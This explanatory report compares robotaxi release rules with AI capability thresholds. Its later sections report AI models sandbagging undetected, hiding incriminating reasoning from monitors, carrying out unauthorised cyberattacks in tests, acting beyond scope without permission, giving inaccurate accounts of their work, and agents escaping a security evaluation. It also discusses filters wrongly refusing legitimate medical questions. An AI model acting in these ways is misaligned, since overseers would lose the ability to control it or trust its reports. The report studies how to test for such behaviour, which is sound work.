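None of these duties sets a pass mark for a degraded condition. The two time limits come closest, but the company only has to certify that it meets them, and the certificate does not include the number of calls or messages the staff can handle at once. An official could check the first limit by making 59 unannounced calls. If staff answered every call within 30 seconds, the official could be 95 percent confident that they do so at least 95 percent of the time. That result would hold only for the workload on the days of the calls, so the official should make some calls during a drill in which the whole fleet needs help.

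A company can provide much better evidence in its safety case. The safety case must cover the events that make a car request remote assistance, the response times, and how the company tests its incident plans, such as through simulations and dry runs. It may also explain how testing covers unsafe situations the developer has not yet identified. A careful company could include the results of thousands of network-loss trials, but a company could also describe its procedures without giving a failure rate.

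The department then decides whether the testing shows that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". It can request more information and consult outside experts. This kind of judgement has advantages, because a single pass mark might be too strict for ten cars and too lenient for a thousand. But a company cannot know in advance what would count as failing, and the public cannot check whether two applicants had to meet the same standard. As a compromise, each applicant could propose a pass mark for every condition on its list, and the department could publish the marks it accepts before the tests begin.

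Such a list could also help build public trust. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argued in an interview for *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) that companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limits.

### Removing a condition, or adding a thousand cars

Under California DMV rules, a company whose permit excludes fog, for example, must get the department to approve an amended permit before it can deploy vehicles in fog. For the amendment, the company must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks, across the intended operational design domain.

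This is the closest California comes to a gate on a named condition, because permission to operate in fog depends on new evidence. However, the rule does not specify how many of the 25,000 miles must be in fog. If 2 percent of them are, the company will have driven 500 miles in fog, or about 20 hours at 25 mph. The company can use simulation data as well as road data in its updated safety case, which is sensible only if somebody has checked the simulator against real fog. A better rule would set a minimum number of separate fog encounters and a maximum number of failures.

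A company also needs an amended permit to add a type of road, a new area, different hours or another model of car, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. It does not need a new approval just to run more cars on the same streets, even if it goes from 100 to 1,000, although its safety case may mention the expected fleet size. The company only has to notify the department of changes to its remote assistants. The rules therefore do not require approval for changes in the number of cars or remote assistants, which together determine how long a stranded car waits for help.

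Waymo's expansion shows that permitted area and fleet size can change separately. On 21 November 2025 the DMV extended the company's permit to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. The permit had previously covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo had not announced a timetable for using the new areas. A year later, Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported more than 1,000 Waymo cars in Los Angeles alone. A limit on the number of cars would have given the DMV a natural point at which to require a load drill.

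### Reports and restrictions after release

Once its cars are in service, a company must report immobilised vehicles every quarter. The California DMV considers a driverless car immobilised when it stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue by itself, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely.

This definition leaves out some of the most useful evidence. If a car waits ten minutes at a dark signal for a remote assistant to confirm that the way is clear, then drives on by itself, it does not count as immobilised. Ten cars could block a junction this way without the quarterly report showing any immobilisations. Reporting how long cars wait for assistance, and how many are waiting at once, would reveal an overload while it was still small.

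Section 228.22 of the California DMV's rules lets the department restrict a fleet already on the road, including by requiring a person on board. The department can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that somebody could suffer a severe injury before an investigation is complete. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

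To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has corrected the problem, and the department decides whether it is satisfied, again without a pass mark in the rules. The penalty then works somewhat like a gate, because the cars may not return until the company has produced evidence.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the San Francisco blackout, but that a backlog formed because too many of them requested remote confirmation at once, as they were programmed to do.

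A gate could have tested this in two steps. First, engineers could have switched off the traffic signals on a closed site and measured how often a car requested confirmation and how long each answer took. Second, they could have connected a simulated fleet to the real remote staff and sent requests at the rate expected in a city-wide outage, using the earlier load calculation for a growing fleet. They could also have repeated the drill with the mobile network slowed or cut off.

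Such a test would very probably have caught the fault, because the requests were part of the design, not an unknown bug, and a power cut is among the first conditions most teams would list. But a test that spread the requests evenly over the day could have missed it. If one crossing in ten had led to a request, 7,000 crossings would have produced 700 requests, or about one a minute over twelve hours. If half of those had come in the first hour, the staff would have received almost six a minute.

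The April rules would not clearly have required either version. They cover lost or degraded communication links, but much of the trouble here was a queue for staff on links that worked. The safety case must include response times for remote assistance, but the rules do not specify at what load. An applicant could report the average for a normal week, which would not show how long responses would take in a blackout.

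### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also lists traffic disruptions during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks among Waymo's difficulties. The city knows the date a year ahead, so the fireworks are easier to prepare for than a blackout. A big display can bring closed streets, officers directing traffic by hand, crowds on the road, a congested mobile network and thousands of people wanting a ride home at once.

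The simplest precaution would have been to keep the cars away from the waterfront for the evening, which requires only a map and a clock. This would not have prevented trouble on the surrounding streets, where the diverted traffic goes. To test for that, the company could have simulated the city closing a dozen streets and the whole fleet rerouting, then counted the junctions the cars blocked. The simulation would plausibly have caught a problem caused by many cars choosing the same detour or asking for help at once. It would have been much less likely to catch a car misreading an officer's hand signals. Testing for that requires a closed site with real people.

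California's rule on emergency messages took effect on 1 July, three days before the fireworks. Police and firefighters can tell a company to clear an area, and the company must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. The limit applies only to sending the instruction, so a company can meet it even if a car is stuck behind a crowd for an hour. A drill for such an event should measure the time until the last car has left the area.

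In July, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, told robotaxi companies, "Prove it before you deploy it." Under the DMV's rules, a company must notify the city in writing of the streets and hours it will operate and its starting date, but it does not need the city's consent to get a permit. Lurie's demand can work as a gate only if someone with the power to refuse a permit turns it into conditions and pass marks. The city could still supply much of the content, since its fire and transport departments know which streets must stay clear and which events close them.

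### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. The first incursions in its recall filing occurred in April 2026. The Washington Times (2026) gives the dates and places of 13 incursions in the spring, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports another 11 in the autumn.

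| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp-closure signs and enters a construction zone in the Phoenix area |
| 19 April | Five more do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to update the software |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
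| 29 July | Freeway service begins to return, starting in Phoenix |
| From 1 October | Eleven more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The DMV bans driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, with the remedy still in development |

The company described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The company said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July describes the defect in the same words.

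The two causes need different tests. Testers could use cones on an empty track to check whether a car recognises a closed lane. They would have to add a hazard, such as a lorry drifting across the line or a car braking hard ahead, to check whether the car would swerve into a lane it recognises as closed. A developer that tested cones and sudden hazards separately could have found nothing wrong.

Testing the combination would plausibly have caught the fault, because seven cars made the mistake in one area on one day. If a car entered the closed lanes in one of every 50 such trials, 149 trials would have had a 95 percent chance of revealing the fault at least once. The trials should use many different layouts of cones, signs and lights.

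The current mileage rule would have been a weaker check. Adding freeways to a permit now counts as adding a new type of road, which requires 25,000 test miles. If a car met an active closure once every 500 miles, it would meet about 50 in that distance. Handling all 50 without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 percent per closure.

### Corrections without a test

Waymo's cars kept entering freeway closures after each correction. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the filing on an earlier restriction on freeway driving, which was to last until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Seven cars then entered closed lanes on 18 May. According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), the June update was meant to make the cars detect and avoid closed construction zones. Eleven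 more entries followed, starting on 1 October. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain to reduce their exposure to freeway closures, but Infobae reports three more entries on 9 November.

It is unclear whether those three cars prompted the ban. The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), citing a department spokesman, dates that incident to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the 9th better. If it was the 9th, the narrower limits had already failed when the department acted. If it was the 5th, there were two groups of three cars within five days.

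The counts alone are not enough to tell whether the June update helped, because the fleet had grown and the cars may have met very different numbers of closures in the two periods. There were 13 entries in a little over five weeks in the spring and 11 in about six weeks in the autumn. If the cars met five times as many closures in the autumn, the update removed most of the fault. Waymo should be able to count these encounters from its own records, and a regulator could require the figure before any return to service.

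School buses present a similar problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped buses. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that federal investigators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the software update had worked, and that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

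Returning to freeways gradually, starting in one city, was a reasonable way to limit the damage from a bad update, but it could not replace a test in closed lanes.

### The ban and the conditions for return

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public six days later. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that it applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. The department told KQED that it acted because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people and equipment were present. It also cited a 6 November incident on Interstate 280. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) describes several officers using their patrol cars to block the robotaxi before it stayed back with the other traffic.

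Waymo replied that the encounters on Highway 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and to carry passengers on surface streets. Infobae reports that the new recall covers about 4,500 vehicles. Under the April rules, the department can also suspend cars whose driving system is under an open recall, so it could have imposed more than a freeway ban.

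The ban will last until Waymo shows that its fixes work. According to CBS News, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department has not announced a pass mark for any of these.

A pass mark such as one failure in 100 would be far too lenient. If the fleet meets 1,000 freeway closures a week, eleven entries in six weeks is one in about 545 closures, while that pass mark would allow ten entries every week. To require a tenfold improvement on the autumn rate, the department would have to set the limit below one entry in about 5,450 closures. Showing that the fleet meets this limit at 95 percent confidence would take roughly 16,300 closures without an entry.

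That is a large number, but the specialists could help reach it. If 100 cars with specialists on board each met two closures a night, they would have enough encounters in under three months. The count should include every case in which a specialist had to stop the car from entering one, and several passes through the same closure should count as one trial. Tests on a closed site would have to cover the rarer combinations, such as a closure with a swerving lorry beside it.

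The operator could also keep the cars off any stretch of freeway where the highway authority has scheduled work. The cars would then meet far fewer roadworks, and the operator would depend less on the cars recognising them. The cars would still need to pass a test for emergency repairs and closures that start early, because the schedule would not cover those.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo's strongest answer to its critics is its crash record. Nusca reports that the company compared its record over more than 270 million fully autonomous miles, up to June 2026, with that of statistically comparable human drivers.

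| Type of crash | Waymo's cars compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Causing any injury | 82% fewer |
| Causing a serious injury or worse | 95% fewer |
| Injuring a pedestrian | 93% fewer |

In November 2025 Waymo claimed that its cars had 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The company made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it treats as comparable. Still, the differences are large and have not shrunk as the fleet has grown. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but that its crash rate per million miles was falling.

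These figures are good evidence that ordinary trips in a Waymo injure fewer people than the same trips with a human driver. They are also a reason to take seriously the injuries that could result from delaying deployment.

But an average over 270 million miles contains almost no information about closed freeway lanes. If each of the 13 spring incursions lasted a mile, and those miles were 10,000 times as dangerous as the rest, they would have raised the expected number of crashes by only about 0.05 percent. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything does not appear in the crash figures, so they are also of little use for judging the blackout or the fireworks.

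Waymo could reasonably reply that a risk too small to affect the average is too small to justify a ban. That reply would be stronger if the risk per incursion were known. None of the reports of the 24 incursions mentions an injury, but with so few cases the chance of one could be as high as 12 percent per incursion, at 95 percent confidence. At the autumn's pace of about 95 incursions a year, up to 11 people would be injured annually. The true figure is probably much lower, but because the incursions came in clusters, the lack of reported injuries is weaker evidence than it would be from 24 separate cases. Another problem with the reply is that the people most at risk are road workers, who get no benefit from the service.

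A freeway ban does less harm than suspending the whole service, because Waymo can still provide more than half a million rides a week. Whether the ban makes passengers less safe depends on how they travel instead. Those who take a slower Waymo on surface streets mainly lose time. But if Waymo's crash figures also hold on freeways, some passengers who take the freeway with a human driver will be injured when they would have arrived safely in a Waymo.

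## How AI capability thresholds differ

California took Waymo's cars off the freeways because they did badly at something they were supposed to do. AI companies also hold products back after tests, but often because a model did well at something dangerous. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a model's developer has said stronger safeguards or limits on release must apply.

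### How a threshold works

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

A threshold replaces case-by-case judgement with a written rule. The developer names an ability, chooses a way to test for it, and states which safeguards or limits apply if the model has it.

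OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy its most capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

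*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary, lists what the High level requires in each area. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect the model from theft and, before a public release, protect the public from misuse. In self-improvement, it must only protect the model from theft. The summary also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at the Critical level. This mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI thought a new model might have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting the framework, so it was settling part of the rule while the model was waiting.

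Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations followed by a wider assessment of whether the risk is acceptable, and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 (April 2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes that addition but criticises the framework's thin governance section and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

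Anthropic has moved furthest from a simple table of thresholds. Its early policy tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to named abilities. Anthropic rewrote this voluntary policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is built around a roadmap of safety work and regular Risk Reports, with notes on the old levels in an appendix.

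| Company | Level of ability | How the company judges it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical, in three areas | Capability evaluations | Safeguards before deployment, and at Critical during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, plus tracked levels in some areas | Early-warning evaluations and a wider risk assessment | Safety and security measures, some of which start before the model reaches the level |
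| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels, now in an appendix | Risk Reports, with provisions for external review | Safeguards and a published roadmap of safety work |

AI capability thresholds describe what a model can do, so somebody has to judge whether test results show that ability. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Two careful people could disagree about whether a model had reached that level. Outside reviewers help, provided the company cannot pick lenient ones. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers and to request a review.

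### The two gates side by side

| | Reliability gate | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What people fear | The system fails at a task it should do | The system succeeds at a task that could cause great harm |
| What a high score means | A reason to release | A reason to add safeguards or hold back |
| Who supplies the stress | Weather, worn parts, crowds, power cuts | People looking for a way to misuse the model, and sometimes the model itself |
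| What one bad result shows | Little about the rate, unless the pass mark is strict | That the ability exists |
| What a stage limits | Number of units, places, hours, functions | Who has access, and to which functions |

The risk calculation differs mainly because the stress on an AI model can come from an attacker. Mobile network failures are not timed to do the most damage, so an engineer can estimate how often they happen and multiply by the probability that the system fails during one. An attacker waits for the worst moment and keeps rewording a request until the model complies. Past rates of harmful requests are therefore a poor guide to how often a determined group will make them.

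A single result also means something different in a capability test. A system can have one harmful failure in 4,740 network losses and still meet a pass mark of one in 1,000. But if a model writes one working attack on a well-protected system, that shows it can do so, even if its next thousand attempts fail. Testers should still check that the success was genuine, because the model may have found the answer in a leaked file, or the simulated system may have been left unprotected by mistake.

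A deployment stage that only limits the number of users gives weak protection against a dangerous ability, because one person with full access may be enough to cause the harm. It makes more sense to limit access to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The developer also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it cannot recall a stolen copy the way an operator can recall 20 shuttles to the depot.

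### Fifty-nine attempts without a success

Suppose testers ask a model 59 times to break into a simulated network, and it never succeeds. They can use the formula for the shuttle's clean trials, counting successful attacks instead of harmful failures. They can then say with 95 percent confidence that the model's success rate is below 5 percent, since a model that succeeded 5 percent of the time would have only about a 4.8 percent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of no successes in 59 attempts.

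For a shuttle, a 5 percent limit might be reasonable in a rare and mild condition. Against an attacker it offers little protection, because the attacker can also try 59 times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 59 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the attacker's chance below 5 percent, testers need about 58 trials without a failure for every attempt the attacker might make.

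| Attempts the attacker can make | Success rate the testers must rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 100 | about 1 in 2,000 | about 5,840 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 19,500 | about 58,400 |

The table assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has worked. These assumptions usually hold for a break-in, but less often for instructions for making a poison, since someone with 59 recipes and no laboratory may not know which one is right. Developers can also limit the number of attempts by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests, as long as the attacker cannot easily open new ones.

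### Weak elicitation makes a model look safe

The bound holds only for the prompts and tools the testers used. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full capabilities with better instructions, more time, software tools or extra training.

A model might break into the simulated network in 1 percent of attempts when testers simply ask it to, and in 40 percent when they give it good hacking tools and let it work all night. If the testers simply ask, they have a 55 percent chance of seeing no success in 59 attempts. They might then report a success rate below 5 percent, which would be correct for simple requests but far too low for a skilled attacker. With the tools and the extra time, six attempts would have had a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success.

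METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the usual commitments in company policies. This means working to get a model's best performance in a test. The commitment is needed because developers may lack the incentive to do this. Engineers testing a shuttle want it to do well and will spend weeks improving its performance, but a company that wants to release a model has no such reason to help it do well in a test of breaking into computer systems. Even without cheating, the team can get a result that understates the model's ability if it stops improving the prompts once the results look fine.

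A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This is much less alarming than if the model had done so without being told to, but it still weakens confidence in the test, because the monitors would apparently have missed unprompted sandbagging too.

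More attempts do not solve either problem. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. If there is a 50 percent chance that the testers' method can reveal the ability when it is present, seeing no successes lowers the probability that the model has it from 50 percent to 33 percent. If that chance is only 20 percent, the probability falls to 44 percent. Running 590 attempts instead of 59 changes neither figure if the method is what hides the ability.

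Testers therefore need to measure how often their method detects a hidden ability. They can train a copy of a model to hide an ability it is known to have, then give the copy to a second team that does not know which ability it is. If that team finds the ability in only three of ten cases, finding nothing in the real model is weak evidence that nothing is hidden. At the least, a company should publish the tools, time and number of attempts behind each negative result, so that outsiders can see how hard the testers tried.

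Evidence that a model cannot do something can also go out of date without any change to the model, if somebody writes a better tool for it, whereas evidence about a shuttle goes out of date when the shuttle or its surroundings change.

### GPT-6 Astra, released with limits

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, reaching this level means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

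Under the framework, a model that reaches the threshold can still be deployed if the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI judged that they were. Inside the company, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute, these included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything it did. Staff could not use the model as a coding agent until a restricted period had ended, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply. When members of the public use the model, it refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a security flaw by using it.

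This capability threshold worked roughly as its designers intended. A high score led to restrictions, and the stage was defined by which functions outsiders could use. OpenAI opened the next stage on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that a small group of vetted customers received a model built to find and exploit flaws, and that all approved members of the same programme would get access over the following weeks. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

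Outsiders can't easily tell what would have stopped OpenAI from opening this stage. The customers were vetted, and the same ability lets defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. CNA reports that Mozilla had begun to fix 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. But "the coming weeks" is only a schedule, and a gate must depend on a test result. OpenAI could have said, for example, that it would admit more customers only after its monitors had caught every planted case of misuse for a set number of weeks.

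OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much harder to trick into harmful answers than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also found the new model better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there. This makes the model harder to monitor, which weakens the safeguards because the release depends on monitoring. OpenAI disclosed the monitoring results prominently and stressed that they came mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

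### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved for its conduct

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. The reason was the model's behaviour rather than a new dangerous ability. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the issue was not simply more power. In tests the model carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation.

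This looks much more like a reliability gate. The model is required to stay within the authorised scope, and a high score would have been a reason to release it. The company feared the model would fail at a task, and one bad run would have shown little except that the failure rate was above zero.

One OpenAI test is even more like a reliability test in degraded conditions. OpenAI built it after an incident in July, in which its agents broke out of a security evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, the test gives a model an impossible or corrupted task and checks whether it goes beyond its scope instead of stopping to ask for help. The corrupted task is a degraded condition, and stopping to ask is a safe state. OpenAI reported results from this kind of test for GPT-6 Astra, but it is unclear whether the same test decided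 what happened to GPT-6.1.

A test that counted only scope violations would give a perfect score to a model that stopped at every obstacle. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model had improved on "model laziness", or giving up before a task is complete, and that Jain described the balance between persistence and permission as difficult. The decision-accuracy score for driving programs would suit this case because it gives equal weight to passing open gaps and stopping at blocked ones. Half the test tasks would have an obstacle that the model may work around, and half would have one where it must stop.

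OpenAI's process lacks two parts of a proper gate, a public numerical threshold and independent review. Jain described a bar but gave no figure for it in the published remarks, so nobody outside the company can tell how narrowly the model missed it. OpenAI also set the bar, ran the tests and made the decision itself. The decision hurt the company, which is some evidence that the bar was real, but it doesn't show that OpenAI will hold the next model to the same bar.

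GPT-6 Astra's record shows why a figure would help. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate is not stated, so half of it could still be high. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, also strongly objects to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment (whether it acts as people intend) from counts on everyday tasks. The objection is sound because ordinary use reveals little about rare conditions, just as a shuttle's ordinary mileage reveals little about how it handles network losses. If one task in 100 contained an impossible instruction, 54,000 tasks would include 540 of them. Even a perfect record on those 540 would only show that the violation rate on such tasks is below about one in 180.

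Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cyber exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the share of runs in which each model completed an unauthorised attack on software that other programs depend on.

| Model | Runs with a completed, unauthorised attack |
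|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The last figure shows that the model can carry out such an attack and gives a minimum for how often it can do so. It is also a measure of reliability, because it is the rate at which the model failed to stay in scope, and that rate is very poor. In some runs the model reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. The institute cautioned that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. The zero for GPT-5.5 does not rule out such attacks, since no attacks in 20 runs, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14 percent.

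OpenAI, by contrast, found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying in scope. Both findings can be true because the tasks and safeguards differed. Anyone designing a gate would have to specify which setting counts, and could not ignore the result without safeguards for a model that attackers will try to steal or trick.

### Ability sets the pass mark

The two Astra decisions are less separate than they look, because the harm from leaving the scope depends on what the model can do once it is outside. A weak model that ignores its instructions wastes somebody's afternoon. A model at the Critical level might break into a hospital. With the earlier risk budget,

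allowed violation rate = acceptable violations per year ÷ obstacles met per year

Suppose an AI agent does 10 million tasks a year, encounters a forbidden shortcut in 1 percent of them, and its developer will accept one serious violation a year. To pass, the agent can take the shortcut at most once in 100,000 encounters. If a new version could do ten times as much damage per violation, the developer would have to accept a tenth as many violations, and the pass mark would tighten to one in a million. The result of a capability test can therefore determine the pass mark for a reliability test.

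The first of these marks needs 299,572 clean trials, which amounted to almost six years on the shuttle's track. That number is feasible for software, because it is between five and six times the number of coding tasks that OpenAI simulated. Making the trials independent is harder, since ten thousand copies of one impossible task with the names changed are closer to one trial than to ten thousand.

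Release criteria for agents must also define the agent's scope. Pan and colleagues recommend a written procedure like the one a junior operator would get, listing permitted tools and targets, prohibited actions, when to stop or ask for help, and which actions need a person's confirmation. They would enforce it through permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive, and give the agent no more authority than an untrusted computer account. These controls would still constrain a model that ignores its instructions. Pan and colleagues also consider a system reliable when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the matter to a person, so a test should not mark that as a failure.

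The size of a deployment matters for AI agents as it does for shuttles. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which one agent delegated work to others through a hierarchy. In some hierarchies, agents violated their authorisation more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even though they completed more of their tasks. An agent can therefore pass tests alone and then break the rules as part of a team. Each stage of release should limit the number of agents working together and the length of the chain, and the tests should use the largest arrangement that the stage permits.

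OpenAI has since moved towards gates of this kind. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to others. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, the company stress-tests the sealed environment by having its strongest models try to escape. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing its most advanced training runs. It cites aviation and nuclear power as examples to follow, but doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous, because each step in ability brings new complexity.

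OpenAI also wants the whole industry to adopt thresholds that a developer may cross only with evidence of adequate safeguards. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the first requirement would be proof that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. That requirement will need a numerical threshold. A monitor either catches a planted violation or misses it, so testers can calculate its reliability with the same formula they use for a shuttle's brakes.

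According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to find the cause of the deceptive behavior, keep the same base model for later versions, and train it further by rewarding the right conduct. The corrected version will need new test tasks, because it may have learned to behave well only in the old ones.

### A hospital may need both

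A hospital that uses a triage assistant built on a general-purpose model in its emergency department depends on both gates. The model's developer has to find out whether the model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a network, and the hospital has to find out whether its nurses can still triage patients when the assistant is slow, wrong or unavailable. A system can pass either gate and fail the other. For example, an assistant built on a model with no dangerous abilities can still fail every time the network drops.

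The safeguards that satisfy the first gate can also cause failures at the second. A filter against chemical weapons may refuse a nurse's question about nerve agents. If it wrongly refuses one in ten questions about chemical exposure, the department might ask ten such questions in an ordinary month and get about one refusal. On the night of a leak at a chemical works, it might ask 200 and get about 20 refusals, when staff are busiest. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily for users whom the company flags as potentially high-risk, and a hospital that suddenly asks 200 questions about nerve agents could conceivably be flagged too.

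The hospital should therefore add chemical accidents to its list of degraded conditions and run role-played cases with the real safeguards on. Fifty-nine varied cases without a wrongful refusal would show that the wrongful refusal rate is below 5 percent. The developer should run separate tests of the model's abilities with the safeguards off, because attackers may get around them.

European law divides the work similarly. The EU AI Act treats systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, so Article 15 will apply to the assistant. Article 55 applies to its underlying model if that model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

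| | Article 15 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The provider of the high-risk system | The provider of the general-purpose model |
| Main duties | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life | Evaluation with adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Faults and backups | As much resilience as possible to faults in the system or its surroundings, for which backup plans are one option | No specific duty to keep the service running |
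| When it applies | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 |

An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the dates for Article 15. A hospital that starts using an assistant now must wait more than a year before it can rely on Article 15 duties, and has to write its own gate in the meantime. Even if Article 15 already applied, it would not be enough on its own, because it sets no failure rate and a provider could meet its wording on backups with a plan that nobody has tried. Article 55 has no pass mark either.

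A company may also apply different rules to the same model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the AI Act and depends on legal limits for computing power. Its Preparedness Framework does not, and may define catastrophic risk differently. A hospital told that a model is "compliant" should ask which framework is meant. Neither framework addresses network losses.

### When the safeguard fails

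If a model is safe to release only because a monitor watches it, the monitor is a safety-critical system. It can crash, slow down or lose its connection, so release should depend on tests of what happens when it does.

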